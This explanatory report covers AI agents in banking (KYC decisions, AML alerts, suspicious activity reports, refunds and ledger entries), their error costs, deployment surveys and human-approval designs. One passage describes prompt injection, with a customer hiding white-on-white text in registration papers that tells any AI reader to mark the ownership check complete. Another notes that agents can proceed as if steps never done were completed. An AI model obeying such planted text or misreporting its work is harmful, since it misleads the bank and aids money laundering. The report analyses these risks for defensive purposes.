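# AI agents in financial services: KYC decisions, suspicious activity reports, money movement and ledger entries

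## What AI agents do in banks, and the checks they work within

An AI agent is a language model that plans steps and acts through software tools, with limited human direction. Banks and payment firms use agents for many kinds of office work, some of which leads the firm to accept or refuse a customer, report someone to the authorities, pay money out, or change the record of who owns what. People and conventional software have done these jobs for decades, under rules about who may approve what. It is unclear how those rules should apply when a language model proposes the action.

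### From text to act

A language model on its own only produces text, so it cannot issue a refund. In an agent, a program around the model supplies a list of tools, such as looking up an order, searching a sanctions list or issuing a refund. Each tool has a name and a set of required details. To use one, the model writes a tool call, which is a request (in substance, "refund $40 on order 17") in a fixed format that another system can process. The surrounding program attaches the firm's credentials and passes the request to the payment system, which pays the refund. The result comes back as text, which the model uses to choose its next step.

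*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) defines agentic AI in much the same way, as a system that receives a goal, breaks it into sub-tasks, selects and calls tools, observes the intermediate results and revises its approach.

The harm an agent can do depends largely on which tools it has. Looking up an order changes nothing, so an agent that can only look things up can do harm only through how people use its answers. With a refund tool, the same model can spend money, and its error rate is no lower. The payment system will handle a well-formed request the same way whether or not the reasoning behind it was sound.

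A pre-execution control is a check that a proposed action must pass after the model writes the request and before the other system carries it out. It can be a person clicking "approve" or a few lines of code that compare the $40 with the price of order 17.

### One customer, from application to suspicious activity report

Suppose a small furniture importer in the United States applies for a business account. The bank must establish who the customer is and what risk it poses, through checks known as KYC (know your customer). For a company, the bank collects registration papers, identifies the directors and the people who ultimately own it, searches sanctions lists and press coverage, and asks what the account will be used for. The importer says it expects to receive about $30,000 a month, nearly all of it in transfers from furniture shops.

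An agent can do much of the gathering. It can extract names from the documents, run the searches, flag an address that differs between two forms and draft a risk rating. The importer is given or denied an account only when the bank closes the case with a KYC disposition, the decision to accept, refuse, restrict, escalate or exit the customer.

Once the bank accepts the importer, monitoring software compares its payments with a set of rules and with the customer's expected pattern. Most such software is older and simpler than a language model. Five months later, the importer deposits cash on eight days out of ten, each time just below the amount that a bank must report automatically, and wires most of the money abroad. In those ten days it pays in more than twice what it had expected to receive in a month. The software raises an anti-money-laundering (AML) alert, which someone must clear or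 investigate.

In first-level triage, the next step, an analyst with a long queue briefly checks whether an ordinary explanation fits the alert. Monitoring rules are broad, and many alerts concern something as harmless as a good week's trade. The analyst either closes the alert with a written reason or escalates it. An agent seems well suited to this work, since most of it is reading. It can fetch the KYC file, compare the recent payments with it and draft the reason. But closing an alert is also an act with consequences. If the agent closes this one, quite possibly nobody will look at the eight deposits again.

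Here the analyst escalates the alert to a second-level investigator, who reconstructs what happened. The investigator checks where the cash came from, who received the wires, whether other customers of the bank pay the same people, and whether earlier alerts on this account were dismissed. The investigator may ask the importer for invoices, but carefully, because the bank must not let a customer learn of a report. An agent can assemble the timeline and trace the recipients across thousands of payments, which is slow work for a person.

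A named officer, called the money laundering reporting officer in British firms, then usually decides whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). The test is suspicion, which requires far less evidence than proof. A SAR is a confidential report of suspected crime that the bank sends to the national financial intelligence unit, which in the United States is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. It consists of a form with boxes for names, accounts and amounts, and the SAR narrative, which is free text that describes who did what, when, where and how, and explains why it is suspicious. For the importer, the narrative would cover the eight deposits with their dates and branches, the wires, how this activity differed from the transfers from shops that the importer had told the bank to expect, and whatever the importer said about invoices.

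Drafting such a narrative from a case file is an obvious use for a language model, but invented details are hard to spot because a wrong branch or date reads as smoothly as a right one. Once the officer has approved the text, the bank submits the report electronically. It continues to monitor the account and may revisit the KYC disposition and restrict the customer or end the relationship.

Only a few steps in this process change anything outside the file: accepting the importer, closing or escalating the alert, deciding to file, submitting the report, and closing the account. The rest is preparation. An agent may therefore do nine-tenths of the work without taking any of these steps, or take one of them while doing very little else.

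### Refunds, transfers and the ledger

Money movement involves less reading and fewer steps before the agent acts. A refund returns money that a customer has already paid, so it can be checked against the earlier payment. A refund for order 17, for example, should not exceed what that order cost. A transfer is a new payment to whichever payee the instruction names. It has no earlier payment to limit it, so the limit has to come from something else, such as the balance, a cap on the amount or a list of approved payees.

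Both appear in the ledger, the accounting record of who owns or owes what. Posting an entry there is called a ledger write. Ledgers use double entry, which means that each event goes into at least two accounts and the debits must equal the credits. A debit raises an asset or lowers a liability, and a credit does the reverse. Suppose a payment firm holds $1,000 for a shop. The cash is the firm's asset, and the $1,000 it owes the shop is its liability. The firm refunds $40 to the buyer of order 17, then sends $500 to a supplier on the shop's instructions.

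| Event | Debit | Credit | Owed to the shop afterwards | Cash afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening position | | | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Refund on order 17 | Owed to the shop, $40 | Cash, $40 | $960 | $960 |
| Transfer to the supplier | Owed to the shop, $500 | Cash, $500 | $460 | $460 |

The two right-hand columns agree after every line, which serves as a check. If an agent posts a debit of $40 against a credit of $400, the entry does not balance and accounting software will normally reject it. But this check misses some errors. If the agent posts the refund twice but pays it once, debits still equal credits, and someone has to compare the ledger with the bank statement to find the error. If the agent takes the $40 from the wrong shop's balance, the ledger balances and the cash matches the bank statement too. The error is then found only when someone goes back to order 17 or the other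 shop complains.

### Old checks and a new weakness

Financial firms have long assumed that clerks make mistakes and that a few steal. Their standard safeguard is maker-checker, also called four eyes, which requires one party to propose an action and a different party to approve it. For example, a clerk who enters a $500 transfer cannot also release it, so a bad payment goes out only if two people make the same mistake or conspire.

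The rule still makes sense when the maker is an agent, but someone has to decide who or what counts as a different party. A person clearly counts, but a second agent that runs on the same model and reads the same documents may not, because whatever misled the first agent may well mislead the second.

Unlike clerks, agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, which is text hidden in material an agent reads that makes it follow someone else's instructions. The furniture importer could have added an instruction, in white text on a white page of its registration papers, for any AI system reading the page to record the ownership check as complete. A clerk would not see the instruction, and would be unlikely to think it came from the bank if they did. A language model receives the bank's instructions and the customer's document as the same kind of text, and it may act on either. So a stranger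 who can get a document to the agent has some chance of influencing how it uses its tools.

The damage depends on the blast radius, which is how far the harm from one wrong action or a repeated error spreads before someone stops and repairs it.

### How far deployment has gone

The most detailed recent count of financial firms using AI agents comes from Britain. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth in its series of surveys with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full version, which had the detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

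Much of the use counted in the headline figure involves limited autonomy. Staff productivity tools and coding agents were the most common types. DIGIT reports that 80% of the full-survey firms used agents for decision support, 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two of the 105 firms, had agents with broad autonomy, which can initiate and execute actions with limited real-time human involvement. These shares add up to more than 100%, so many firms must run several kinds of agent.

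Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% of respondents expected to use agents for sensitive activities such as initiating payments, executing trades or approving customer outcomes. For automated customer communications, the figure was 16%, or 34% with planned use. According to *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, most of the agents recommend actions while people remain responsible for deciding and executing. An agent that drafts the reason for closing an AML alert would presumably count as decision support. One that issues the KYC decision itself would be closer to "approving customer outcomes", for which few respondents use or plan to use agents.

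The survey's results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector, and comparisons with the 2024 edition need care because both the respondents and the questions changed, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) explains. Lewis Silkin notes that ten respondents accounted for 43% of all the AI systems in the survey and 62% of those that firms rated as highly material, so percentages of firms are a poor guide to how many cases agents handle. Human approval and review before a system goes live were widespread, but DIGIT reports that only around half of the firms had ongoing monitoring, and about the same share reviewed their systems periodically.

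Worldwide figures are lower. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, at the University of Cambridge, surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026 and found that 52% were actively adopting agentic AI. Of all the firms surveyed, 29% were still piloting it and 23% were at the more mature stages, which the centre calls scaling and transforming. Adoption was higher among fintechs (57%) than traditional institutions (45%). Participation was voluntary, and the centre warns that firms more engaged with AI may have been more likely to reply. The answers are self-assessed, and 37% of respondents had fewer than 50 staff.

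The two samples have little in common, so the difference between 52% and 80% is not a reliable measure of growth. Some growth is likely, since the British results came out nine months after the Cambridge survey closed.

Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission surveyed 20 large financial institutions and their 78 licensed affiliates in the city in July and August 2026. It found 30% using agentic AI in their operations and 25% piloting it, HK01 reports in *代理型AI席捲金融業*. The main uses were finding data, drafting content, writing software and running operational workflows, along with some trading-related activities. Ninety per cent of the institutions had connected AI tools to their internal systems. An agent needs such a connection to act, though the connection does not necessarily allow it to.

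CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, in which 62% of financial services firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave the agents autonomy. The British figure is only 2%, most likely because it uses a narrower definition of autonomy. It counts only agents with broad freedom to start and finish actions, while a looser definition would include every agent that executes anything within predefined rules, which 46% of the British firms already had. The British breakdown is more useful for understanding what agents may do to customers and their money, because it separates agents by how much freedom they have.

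### Between the proposal and its effect

A bank has a human in the loop when agents prepare cases and a person approves each decision before it takes effect. Many in the industry doubt that this arrangement can last. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that participants from banks and insurers discussed how agentic AI challenges it at meetings in late 2025. Several suggested that risk management should put more weight on testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes. In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said that firms probably could not count on a person to approve everything an agent does, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026). HK01 reports that the Hong Kong regulator similarly does not insist on human approval of every output or action, but wants controls in proportion to an application's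 authority and potential impact.

The firm is still responsible for the refund or the report. According to Legal 500, the FCA and three other British regulators said in a joint statement of October 2026 that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it. The statement was about personal agents, which act on a user's behalf. The dispute is about what must happen between an agent proposing an action and that action taking effect.

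One view is that a person must decide every case, from the $40 refund to the SAR. A second is that approval should depend on the action's risk. The refund might then go through without prior approval, with a human on the loop who intervenes only when needed, while closing the importer's account would need an officer's approval. A third view is that the authority should sit with a policy gate, which is ordinary software outside the model that allows, blocks or escalates a proposed action by fixed rules. Such a gate blocks a refund larger than the original order, whatever reasons the agent gives.

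## Why a wrong refund, ledger entry, KYC decision or SAR is costly

The three views differ on how much checking an agent's action needs. The amount needed depends partly on what a mistake would cost. A $40 refund to the wrong shopper costs the firm at most $40. If the agent repeats the mistake all day, or makes an error in a customer file that other software relies on, the cost can be far higher.

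### The parts of a blast radius

How much harm an agent's error causes depends on five things. The first is how fast and how often the agent acts, because it can repeat a mistake hundreds of times in a morning. The second is how long the error goes unnoticed, and the third is how much of the harm the firm can undo once it finds out. The fourth is whether the error spreads into other systems because people or software act on a wrong record. The fifth is whether there are legal consequences, since a firm can have broken the law even if it later corrects everything.

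A rough formula covers speed, detection and reversibility:

loss = actions per hour × error rate × hours to detection × value per error × share not recovered

Suppose an agent issues 600 refunds an hour and gets six of them (1%) wrong. If nobody notices for eight hours, the agent will have issued 48 wrong refunds. At $80 each, the firm has paid out $3,840 in error. If it recovers half, it loses $1,920. These figures are invented, and a firm would have to measure the error rate on its own tasks.

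The formula assumes that errors occur at random, but an agent that misreads one shop's returns policy will get most of that shop's refunds wrong and few others. Such errors are easier to repair, because a search for that shop's refunds finds them all. The formula also leaves out the mistakes that clerks would have made in the agent's place, so a firm deciding whether to use an agent should run the calculation for both agents and clerks.

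How far an error spreads and its legal consequences have no separate factors. A firm could try to include them in the value per error, but that works better for some actions than others. The value of a wrong refund is the amount on the receipt, but wrongly accepting a money launderer as a customer may cost a bank nothing or lead to a criminal fine, and the bank will not know which for years.

### Refunds and transfers

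Refunds are fast and numerous, but each one is small. The firm learns of underpayments sooner because shoppers complain about them. Shoppers usually don't report overpayments, so the firm has to find those itself by comparing refunds with orders. It may be able to charge the card again or deduct the sum from the shop's next payout, though recovering a $40 overpayment can easily cost more than $40. The error also affects the shop's balance and sales figures, but spreads little further. The legal consequence is normally a dispute with a shop or a customer, unless the firm underpays enough people to draw a consumer regulator's attention.

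Splitting the work among several agents adds ways to go wrong. The consultancy Deloitte expects that agents may misidentify which of them is responsible for a step and so repeat or skip it, or may proceed as if another agent had completed a step that never happened. If the repeated step is a refund, the customer would be paid twice. Deloitte gives no count of how often these errors occur.

An outgoing transfer is harder to get back. The payer's bank can ask for its return, but the money is already at another bank, and a fraudster will move it on within minutes, so detection must be very fast to be useful. The payment also affects other systems immediately, because the recipient may spend the money or use it to pay debts. If the recipient is under sanctions, the bank may have broken the law as soon as the money left, even if the money is later returned.

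Even an honest recipient may refuse to return a mistaken payment, as Citibank found. Neither this case nor the other historical cases below involved an AI agent, but they show what such errors cost and which checks caught them. Citibank administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, so it passed Revlon's payments on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020, it intended to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. It also sent them nearly $900 million of its own money, paying off the loan, which was not due until 2023.

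To make this interest payment in Citibank's loan software, staff had to enter it as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then divert the principal to an internal account. Diverting it required them to fill in three fields, and they filled in only one. Three people had to approve the payment, but maker-checker review failed because the checkers shared the maker's misunderstanding. According to the federal district court that heard the case, all three believed that the one field was enough. The software did warn that funds would leave the bank, but staff expected that because the interest was supposed to leave.

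Citibank noticed the next morning and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned it, but others kept about $500 million. In February 2021 the district court ruled that they could keep it, under a doctrine that protects a creditor who receives a mistaken payment of a debt without knowing about the mistake. An appeals court overturned the ruling in September 2022, after Citibank had spent more than two years trying to recover its money.

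### Ledger entries

An accountant can reverse a wrong ledger entry by posting an equal and opposite one, but this does not reverse decisions already based on the error. Although posting an entry moves no money, other systems use the ledger to decide how much a customer may withdraw, what a shop's next payout should be, or whether a branch has lost cash. An agent can post entries as fast as the system accepts them, so there may be a very large number of them.

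In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, the Financial Times reported in February 2025. Sanctions screening had held up the original payments, and an employee re-entered them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field on that screen came pre-filled with fifteen zeros, which the employee should have deleted. A second employee assigned to check the entry approved it. A third noticed a problem with the bank's account balances about 90 minutes after the entry posted, and Citigroup reversed the credit several hours later.

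No money left the bank, and Citigroup said that other controls would have stopped it. As with Revlon, the person checking missed the error. A later look at the balances caught it, though a simple cap on the size of an entry would presumably have blocked it beforehand. The error was also easier to notice because it was so large. If the employee had credited $2,800 instead of $280, the bank's balances would hardly have moved, and the error might have lasted much longer.

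Small discrepancies persisted at Synapse, an American company that connected financial apps with banks. Partner banks held the app customers' money in pooled accounts, and Synapse kept the ledger of how much of each pool belonged to each customer. Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. The next month, the banks froze accounts because they could no longer rely on its records, and more than 100,000 people lost access to about $265 million.

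The court-appointed trustee then compared the records and reported that the banks held between $65 million and $96 million less than customers were owed. Synapse and the banks blamed each other. Federal deposit insurance did not cover the gap, because it pays out when a bank fails and no bank had failed. Comparing Synapse's ledger with the banks' balances daily, customer by customer, should have revealed the discrepancy while it was small. In September 2024 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed requiring banks to keep and reconcile such records daily.

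The Synapse error was hard to reverse because the ledger was itself the main evidence of who owned the money, and there was no independent record to correct it against. An AI agent that posts to a customer ledger could create the same problem for a firm that keeps no separate record of the transactions.

The worst of these cases involved the UK Post Office, which began installing Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Bugs sometimes caused Horizon to report false cash shortfalls. The Post Office demanded that sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run many of the branches, make up the difference, and it prosecuted many of them for theft and false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people based on Horizon data, about 700 of them in cases the Post Office brought itself.

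Sub-postmasters reported the errors from the start, but the Post Office treated their complaints as excuses. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence. The High Court did not establish that bugs could have caused the shortfalls until December 2019, in a case brought by 555 claimants. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in May 2024. By then people had gone to prison or lost their homes, and the public inquiry's July 2025 report found that at least 13 may have killed themselves as a result.

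In the formula, "hours to detection" should therefore mean the time until someone with the power to stop the error accepts that it is an error. A firm that deploys an agent may get the first complaint sooner and still take years to accept the error if its staff assume the agent's record is right and the customer's is wrong.

### KYC dispositions

A KYC agent makes far fewer decisions than a refund agent. But when it wrongly clears a customer, no one has a reason to complain, because the customer has the account they wanted and the bank earns fees.

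Later checks may find the mistake, but US rules have recently made one of these checks less frequent. The National Law Review's *FinCEN’s Proposed CDD Rule* explains that a bank must identify everyone who owns 25% or more of a company and one person who controls it, and verify their identities. The bank may take the customer's word about who owns the company unless it knows of facts that cast reasonable doubt on that answer.

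The bank once had to repeat this for each new account the company opened. Since February 2026, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) has let banks do it only at the first account, and again when such facts emerge or the bank's own risk procedures call for it. The change saves honest customers a lot of paperwork, and a proposal of 17 November 2026 would write it into the regulation. But if an agent overlooks that the furniture importer's address differs between two forms, the bank won't have the fact that would have prompted a second look, and opening another account may not prompt one either.

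Banks must still monitor the account, but the error can spread to monitoring because the software takes the customer's expected pattern from the KYC file. If the agent records the importer's expected monthly receipts as $300,000 instead of $30,000, $60,000 in ten days no longer looks unusual. If other rules raise an alert, an analyst or agent that consults the file will find an apparently good reason to close it. Deloitte describes a similar risk, in which a KYC agent learns a false rule and passes its errors on to anti-money-laundering agents.

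A second invented case shows the effect of slow detection. An agent makes 200 KYC decisions a day and wrongly clears a customer in 2% of them. The bank discovers this after 250 working days, roughly a year. By then it has 1,000 customers whom it should have refused, restricted or investigated further.

| | Refund agent | KYC agent |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per eight-hour working day | 4,800 | 200 |
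| Share wrong | 1% | 2% |
| Working days to detection | 1 | 250 |
| Wrong decisions by then | 48 | 1,000 |

The KYC agent is 24 times slower and still produces about 21 times as many wrong decisions. In the formula, halving either speed or delay halves the loss, but delay matters more in practice because it varies much more. Firms find some errors in an hour and others after ten years, and they can often shorten the delay without slowing the work.

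For example, the bank could have someone recheck ten of the 200 decisions each day, chosen at random. At an error rate of 2%, and if the reviewer recognises an error on seeing one, the first would turn up after five or six working days on average. The bank would then have about 22 wrongly cleared customers instead of 1,000. To get the same result by slowing the agent down, it would have to cut the agent to fewer than five decisions a day. (One error does not prove that there is a pattern, of course, so the bank would also have to follow it up.)

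AI may also reduce the number of errors. Financial firms have reported faster and more accurate KYC checks, according to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities. While a bank is clearing a backlog, an agent that halves the error rate but handles five times as many cases makes two and a half times as many errors a day. After that, the number of cases depends on the number of applicants, so the lower error rate means fewer errors.

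A bank can close an account it wrongly cleared, but it cannot recall money the customer has already sent abroad, and reviewing 1,000 files again takes a lot of analysts' time. The legal consequences could be severe, because a regulator may conclude that the bank failed in its duty to know its customers and, for any who were laundering money, in its duty to report.

An honest applicant that an agent wrongly refuses often does not know why, and will probably go to another bank. The bank that refused it loses some fees and never sees the good behaviour that would show the refusal was a mistake. Systematic wrongful refusals can therefore go unnoticed for as long as wrongful clearances, unless the bank reconsiders a sample of its refusals. The bank can reverse a refusal by opening the account, but a small business that has been unable to take payments for two months may have closed by then. If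 the bank keeps the applicant on an internal list that other departments rely on, they will refuse it too.

A bank cannot make its KYC agent safe just by having it refuse anyone who looks doubtful, because refusals carry their own legal risk. If the agent turns away customers of one nationality or religion more often than others, the bank may face a discrimination claim even if nobody intended to discriminate. Banks in the United States also face political pressure against "debanking", the refusal or closure of accounts for reasons such as the customer's politics. *Bank Regulatory News And Trends* (Hare, Steelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, found problematic debanking practices at nine large ones.

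### Suspicious activity reports

A bank can mishandle a SAR in four ways, each of which the law covers in detail: it can fail to file the report, file it late, include false facts or let the subject find out about it.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, an American bank must file a SAR on transactions that add up to at least $5,000 if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect any of the following:

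- the money comes from illegal activity, or the transaction is meant to disguise such money;
- the transaction is designed to evade the requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American anti-money-laundering law;
- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is not the sort expected of this customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts.

National banks must also report other suspected federal crimes that involve them, and the threshold depends on what they know. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Suspicious Activity Report* sets these minimum totals:

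| What the bank has found | Minimum total |
|---|---|
| Suspected crime by an insider, such as a director or employee | None |
| Suspected crime with an identifiable suspect | $5,000 |
| Suspected crime with no identifiable suspect | $25,000 |
| Suspected money laundering or breach of the Bank Secrecy Act | $5,000 |

Payment firms that count as money services businesses come under a separate rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports by money services businesses of suspicious transactions*.

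The bank has 30 calendar days to file, counted from the day it first detects facts that may be grounds for a report. If it has no suspect on that day, it may take another 30 days to identify one, but it must file within 60 days of detection. If it detects the facts about the importer on 1 March, the report is due by 31 March. For urgent matters, such as ongoing laundering, the bank must also telephone law enforcement immediately.

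The test of suspicion, unlike the thresholds, does not look like something a few lines of code could apply. Banks must automatically report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and splitting up deposits to avoid this report is a crime known as structuring. Deposits just below $10,000 do not alone require a bank to file a SAR, according to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025). The requirement applies when the bank also has reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid the automatic report. A corner shop that takes in $9,500 on a good day may be innocent. The importer's cash gives the bank more reason for suspicion because it does not fit the KYC file.

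An agent that triages alerts can leave SARs unfiled if it misjudges what counts as an innocent explanation, and because it can close alerts much faster than analysts do, the same mistake can affect thousands of cases. The bank may take a very long time to notice. FinCEN does not require a bank to document a decision not to file, and if the bank chooses to, a short statement is usually enough. This saves analysts a lot of paperwork, but if an agent closes an alert and records only "consistent with business activity", a later reviewer has little to test the decision against. If the bank cannot reconstruct what the agent looked at, it will have to investigate the case again from the beginning.

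The bank can still file the SAR once it discovers the omission, but by then the importer's money is abroad. The error also affects later reviews, because the next analyst will see that someone has already investigated the account and found nothing. A national bank and its staff may face supervisory action for a failure to file.

The National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* reports that FinCEN, in a rule it proposed in April 2026, accepted that no institution can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction. The proposal distinguishes between a badly designed compliance programme and a failure to carry out a good one. An analyst who misses one report has probably just failed to carry out the programme, but if an agent dismisses every alert of a certain type, a supervisor could reasonably see a fault in the design.

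If a suspicious activity report (SAR) is filed late, investigators receive the information when the activity is harder to trace, and the bank cannot backdate the filing. It may also be unclear when the filing period began. If an agent listed eight suspicious deposits in its log on 1 March but nobody read the log until 20 April, a supervisor could argue that the bank had detected the facts on 1 March and that the report was nearly three weeks overdue. The regulation refers to detection "by the bank", with no exception for facts that its software found but nobody read. An agent may therefore start deadlines faster than the people who approve its reports can meet them.

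An invented detail in a SAR narrative may never come to light, because the bank must not tell the person named in the report that it exists. That person is best placed to find the mistake, and with most other bank errors the person affected may eventually notice. With a SAR, someone inside the bank or an investigator who checks the story has to find it.

The bank can file a correction, but some people who read the first version may not see it, and an investigator may already have questioned the wrong person or asked for their records. The Code of Federal Regulations also protects banks from liability to the people they report, to the extent that the underlying statute provides. This protection is meant to make banks willing to report on mere suspicion, but it also makes it hard for an innocent person named in a SAR to get compensation. The harm from a false statement therefore falls largely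 on someone outside the bank and does not appear in the bank's loss figures. The bank must keep the supporting documents for five years, so a reviewer can at least compare the narrative with its sources later.

If the subject of a SAR learns of it, they may destroy evidence, move money or flee, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Regulators Clarify* (2026) explains. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with the federal banking regulators, adds that disclosure can deter banks from reporting and endanger the people who file. The confidentiality rule therefore covers the SAR and any information that would reveal its existence. A bank that receives a subpoena for a SAR, such as one from a private litigant, must refuse and notify FinCEN.

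Telling a customer about a suspicious activity report is the least reversible error in this section. An agent can do it in one chat sentence, and no later message can undo it. Detecting the disclosure afterwards does little except let the bank warn investigators.

The rule is also difficult to apply in conversation. According to FinCEN, a bank may ask the importer where its cash comes from, discuss dates and amounts, and say that it is closing the account because of suspicious activity, even if a well-informed customer could guess that there is a SAR. But the bank must not reveal that there is one. A customer-service agent with access to the investigation file could easily do so while trying to explain a delayed payment.

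FinCEN's *SAR Confidentiality Reminder for Internal and External Counsel of Financial Institutions* (2012) extends the confidentiality duty to information that would reveal that no SAR exists, so even a truthful "no" can be a problem. If an agent tells most customers that the bank has not reported them and declines to answer the rest, the refusals reveal who has been reported. FinCEN's suggested precautions include limiting access to people who need to know and logging who looks at a SAR. A bank could apply the first by giving a customer-service agent no access to SARs.

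Unauthorised disclosure of a SAR can be a crime. The 2012 reminder gives maximum penalties of $100,000 per violation in civil cases, and $250,000 and five years in prison in criminal ones. The bank may also owe up to $25,000 a day for weaknesses in its compliance programme that led to the disclosure. The National Law Review describes a bank employee named Mendoza who told the subject of a SAR about it while asking for a bribe. He received six months in prison and a $25,000 civil penalty. An AI agent would more likely disclose a SAR by accident, but the National Law Review's *New Guidance Addresses SAR Confidentiality and Customer Communications* points out that even an inadvertent hint by an employee can expose the bank to penalties and lawsuits. There is little reason to think that a hint from the bank's software would be treated more leniently.

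TD Bank is the most expensive recent example of unfiled suspicious activity reports. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate the Bank Secrecy Act and to commit money laundering, and agreed to pay American authorities about $3 billion. According to the Justice Department, the bank did not automatically monitor 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and 2023. One brought in large amounts of cash and gave gift cards to bank employees.

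TD had set up its monitoring software to exclude some types of payment, so the software could not raise an alert on them, however suspicious they were. Better human approval of alerts would not have helped with those payments, because analysts had no alerts to review. TD's own staff and auditors had raised concerns about the monitoring programme, but the bank was holding down compliance spending and did not fix it. In addition to the fines, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency capped the combined assets of TD's two American banks.

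## First view: agents prepare the case and a person decides

The first view is that an agent should gather the evidence and write the draft, while a person should make every decision that has an effect outside the file, because wrong KYC decisions and SARs are hard to undo. A bank that holds this view gives its agent tools to read the furniture importer's papers and payments, but none to open the account, close the alert or submit the report.

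### How much of the work is preparation

This approach appeals mainly because the bank gets much of the speed without handing over any authority. An analyst who picks up the importer's alert has to collect a lot of information before assessing it. FIS (2026), an American company that supplies software to banks, cites an estimate that analysts spend 40–60% of investigation time assembling data, and another that 90–95% of alerts are false positives. Most of this gathering therefore ends with an analyst closing the alert. Both FIS and AnChain.AI, the source of the first estimate, sell compliance software, so they have a commercial interest in these figures.

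The share seems to be smaller in KYC work. CafeF's *McKinsey*, a Vietnamese news report on an October 2026 McKinsey study, puts data preparation and collection at about 25% of handling time and due diligence at about 30%. The rest goes to opening the file, assessing the risk, writing the report and approving it.

These shares limit how much time an agent can save if it only does the gathering. If gathering takes 60% of an investigation and an agent does all of it instantly, the analyst saves 60% of the time. If the saving is larger, the agent is also doing some of the analysis, or the analyst is doing less of it. The size of a claimed saving is therefore a rough guide to how much judgment has moved from the analyst to the agent.

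McKinsey's main figure is for transaction monitoring investigations, where it has seen banks cut human processing time by more than 40%, according to The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*. McKinsey's earlier article, *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime*, put the productivity gain at only 15–20% where banks used AI to support investigators. The newer agents coordinate a whole investigation instead of helping with single tasks, which may explain the difference. But McKinsey draws on projects it took part in, mostly at European banks, and has an interest in their success.

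McKinsey also checked the agents' and analysts' reports against a checklist and found the agents' reports more complete. This is weak evidence of quality, because a checklist can show that a SAR narrative names a branch but not that the branch is correct.

This division of labour seems to suit agents' strengths. CafeF reports that agents do better on tasks whose results are easy to check against data, and worse at judging whether a customer's behaviour makes sense or whether a damaging news story is about the customer. The first view leaves those judgments to people.

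This arrangement also leaves a named person accountable. An analyst can explain a decision to a supervisor and may lose their job over a careless one, which gives them a reason to look closely that an agent doesn't have. Hans-Georg Beyer, chief credit risk officer at Commerzbank, which contributed to the McKinsey report, said, "AI augments our work, but all judgments remain with our team." Banks describe the same approach in lending. In McKinsey's *The future is agentic*, Marcus Chromik of Deutsche Bank says agents help draft analyses so credit officers can spend their time where their judgment matters.

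Leaving the decision to a person also protects against manipulation. A hidden instruction in the importer's registration papers could still distort the agent's summary, but the account would not open unless a person believed that summary.

### An agent that cannot close a case

In October 2026 FIS began selling its AML Investigations Agent, which is built on this division of labour, to any bank in the United States. FIS owns the agent and runs it in its own private cloud, using Claude models from the AI company Anthropic (The Paypers, 2026). Anthropic staff worked inside FIS's product and compliance teams to help build it.

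The agent first compares the alert with the customer's type, history and expected behaviour. It then gathers evidence from the bank's systems and writes a summary with a recommendation and the reasons for it. FIS says the agent can distinguish a seasonal rise in cash from deposits deliberately kept below the reporting threshold, which is the distinction needed to assess the importer's alert.

Each statement in the summary links to the record, document or cheque image it came from. The analyst confirms or rejects the recommendation, and the agent cannot close a case without that confirmation. A log records the recommendation, the reasoning and the analyst's decision, so a later reviewer would see more than the phrase "consistent with business activity".

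The links make some errors easy to find. If the summary lists a $9,500 deposit by the importer on 3 March, the analyst can open the record and check. But the links don't help the analyst find facts that the agent left out. If the agent never checked whether other customers pay the same recipients abroad, the summary could have a source for every sentence and still be misleading. An agent that starts from the customer's expected behaviour also carries over any mistake in the KYC file, and the link to that file makes the mistake look well supported.

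Amalgamated Bank, which helped FIS design the agent, expects large savings:

| Task | Projected cut in time |
|---|---|
| First-level alert review | More than 90% |
| Second-level investigation | About 98% |
| Preparing the SAR narrative | More than 80% |

All three figures are projections. The bank compared its current process with what it expected the agent to do, and in October it was still deploying the agent. In November, PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* still described the 98% figure as a projection.

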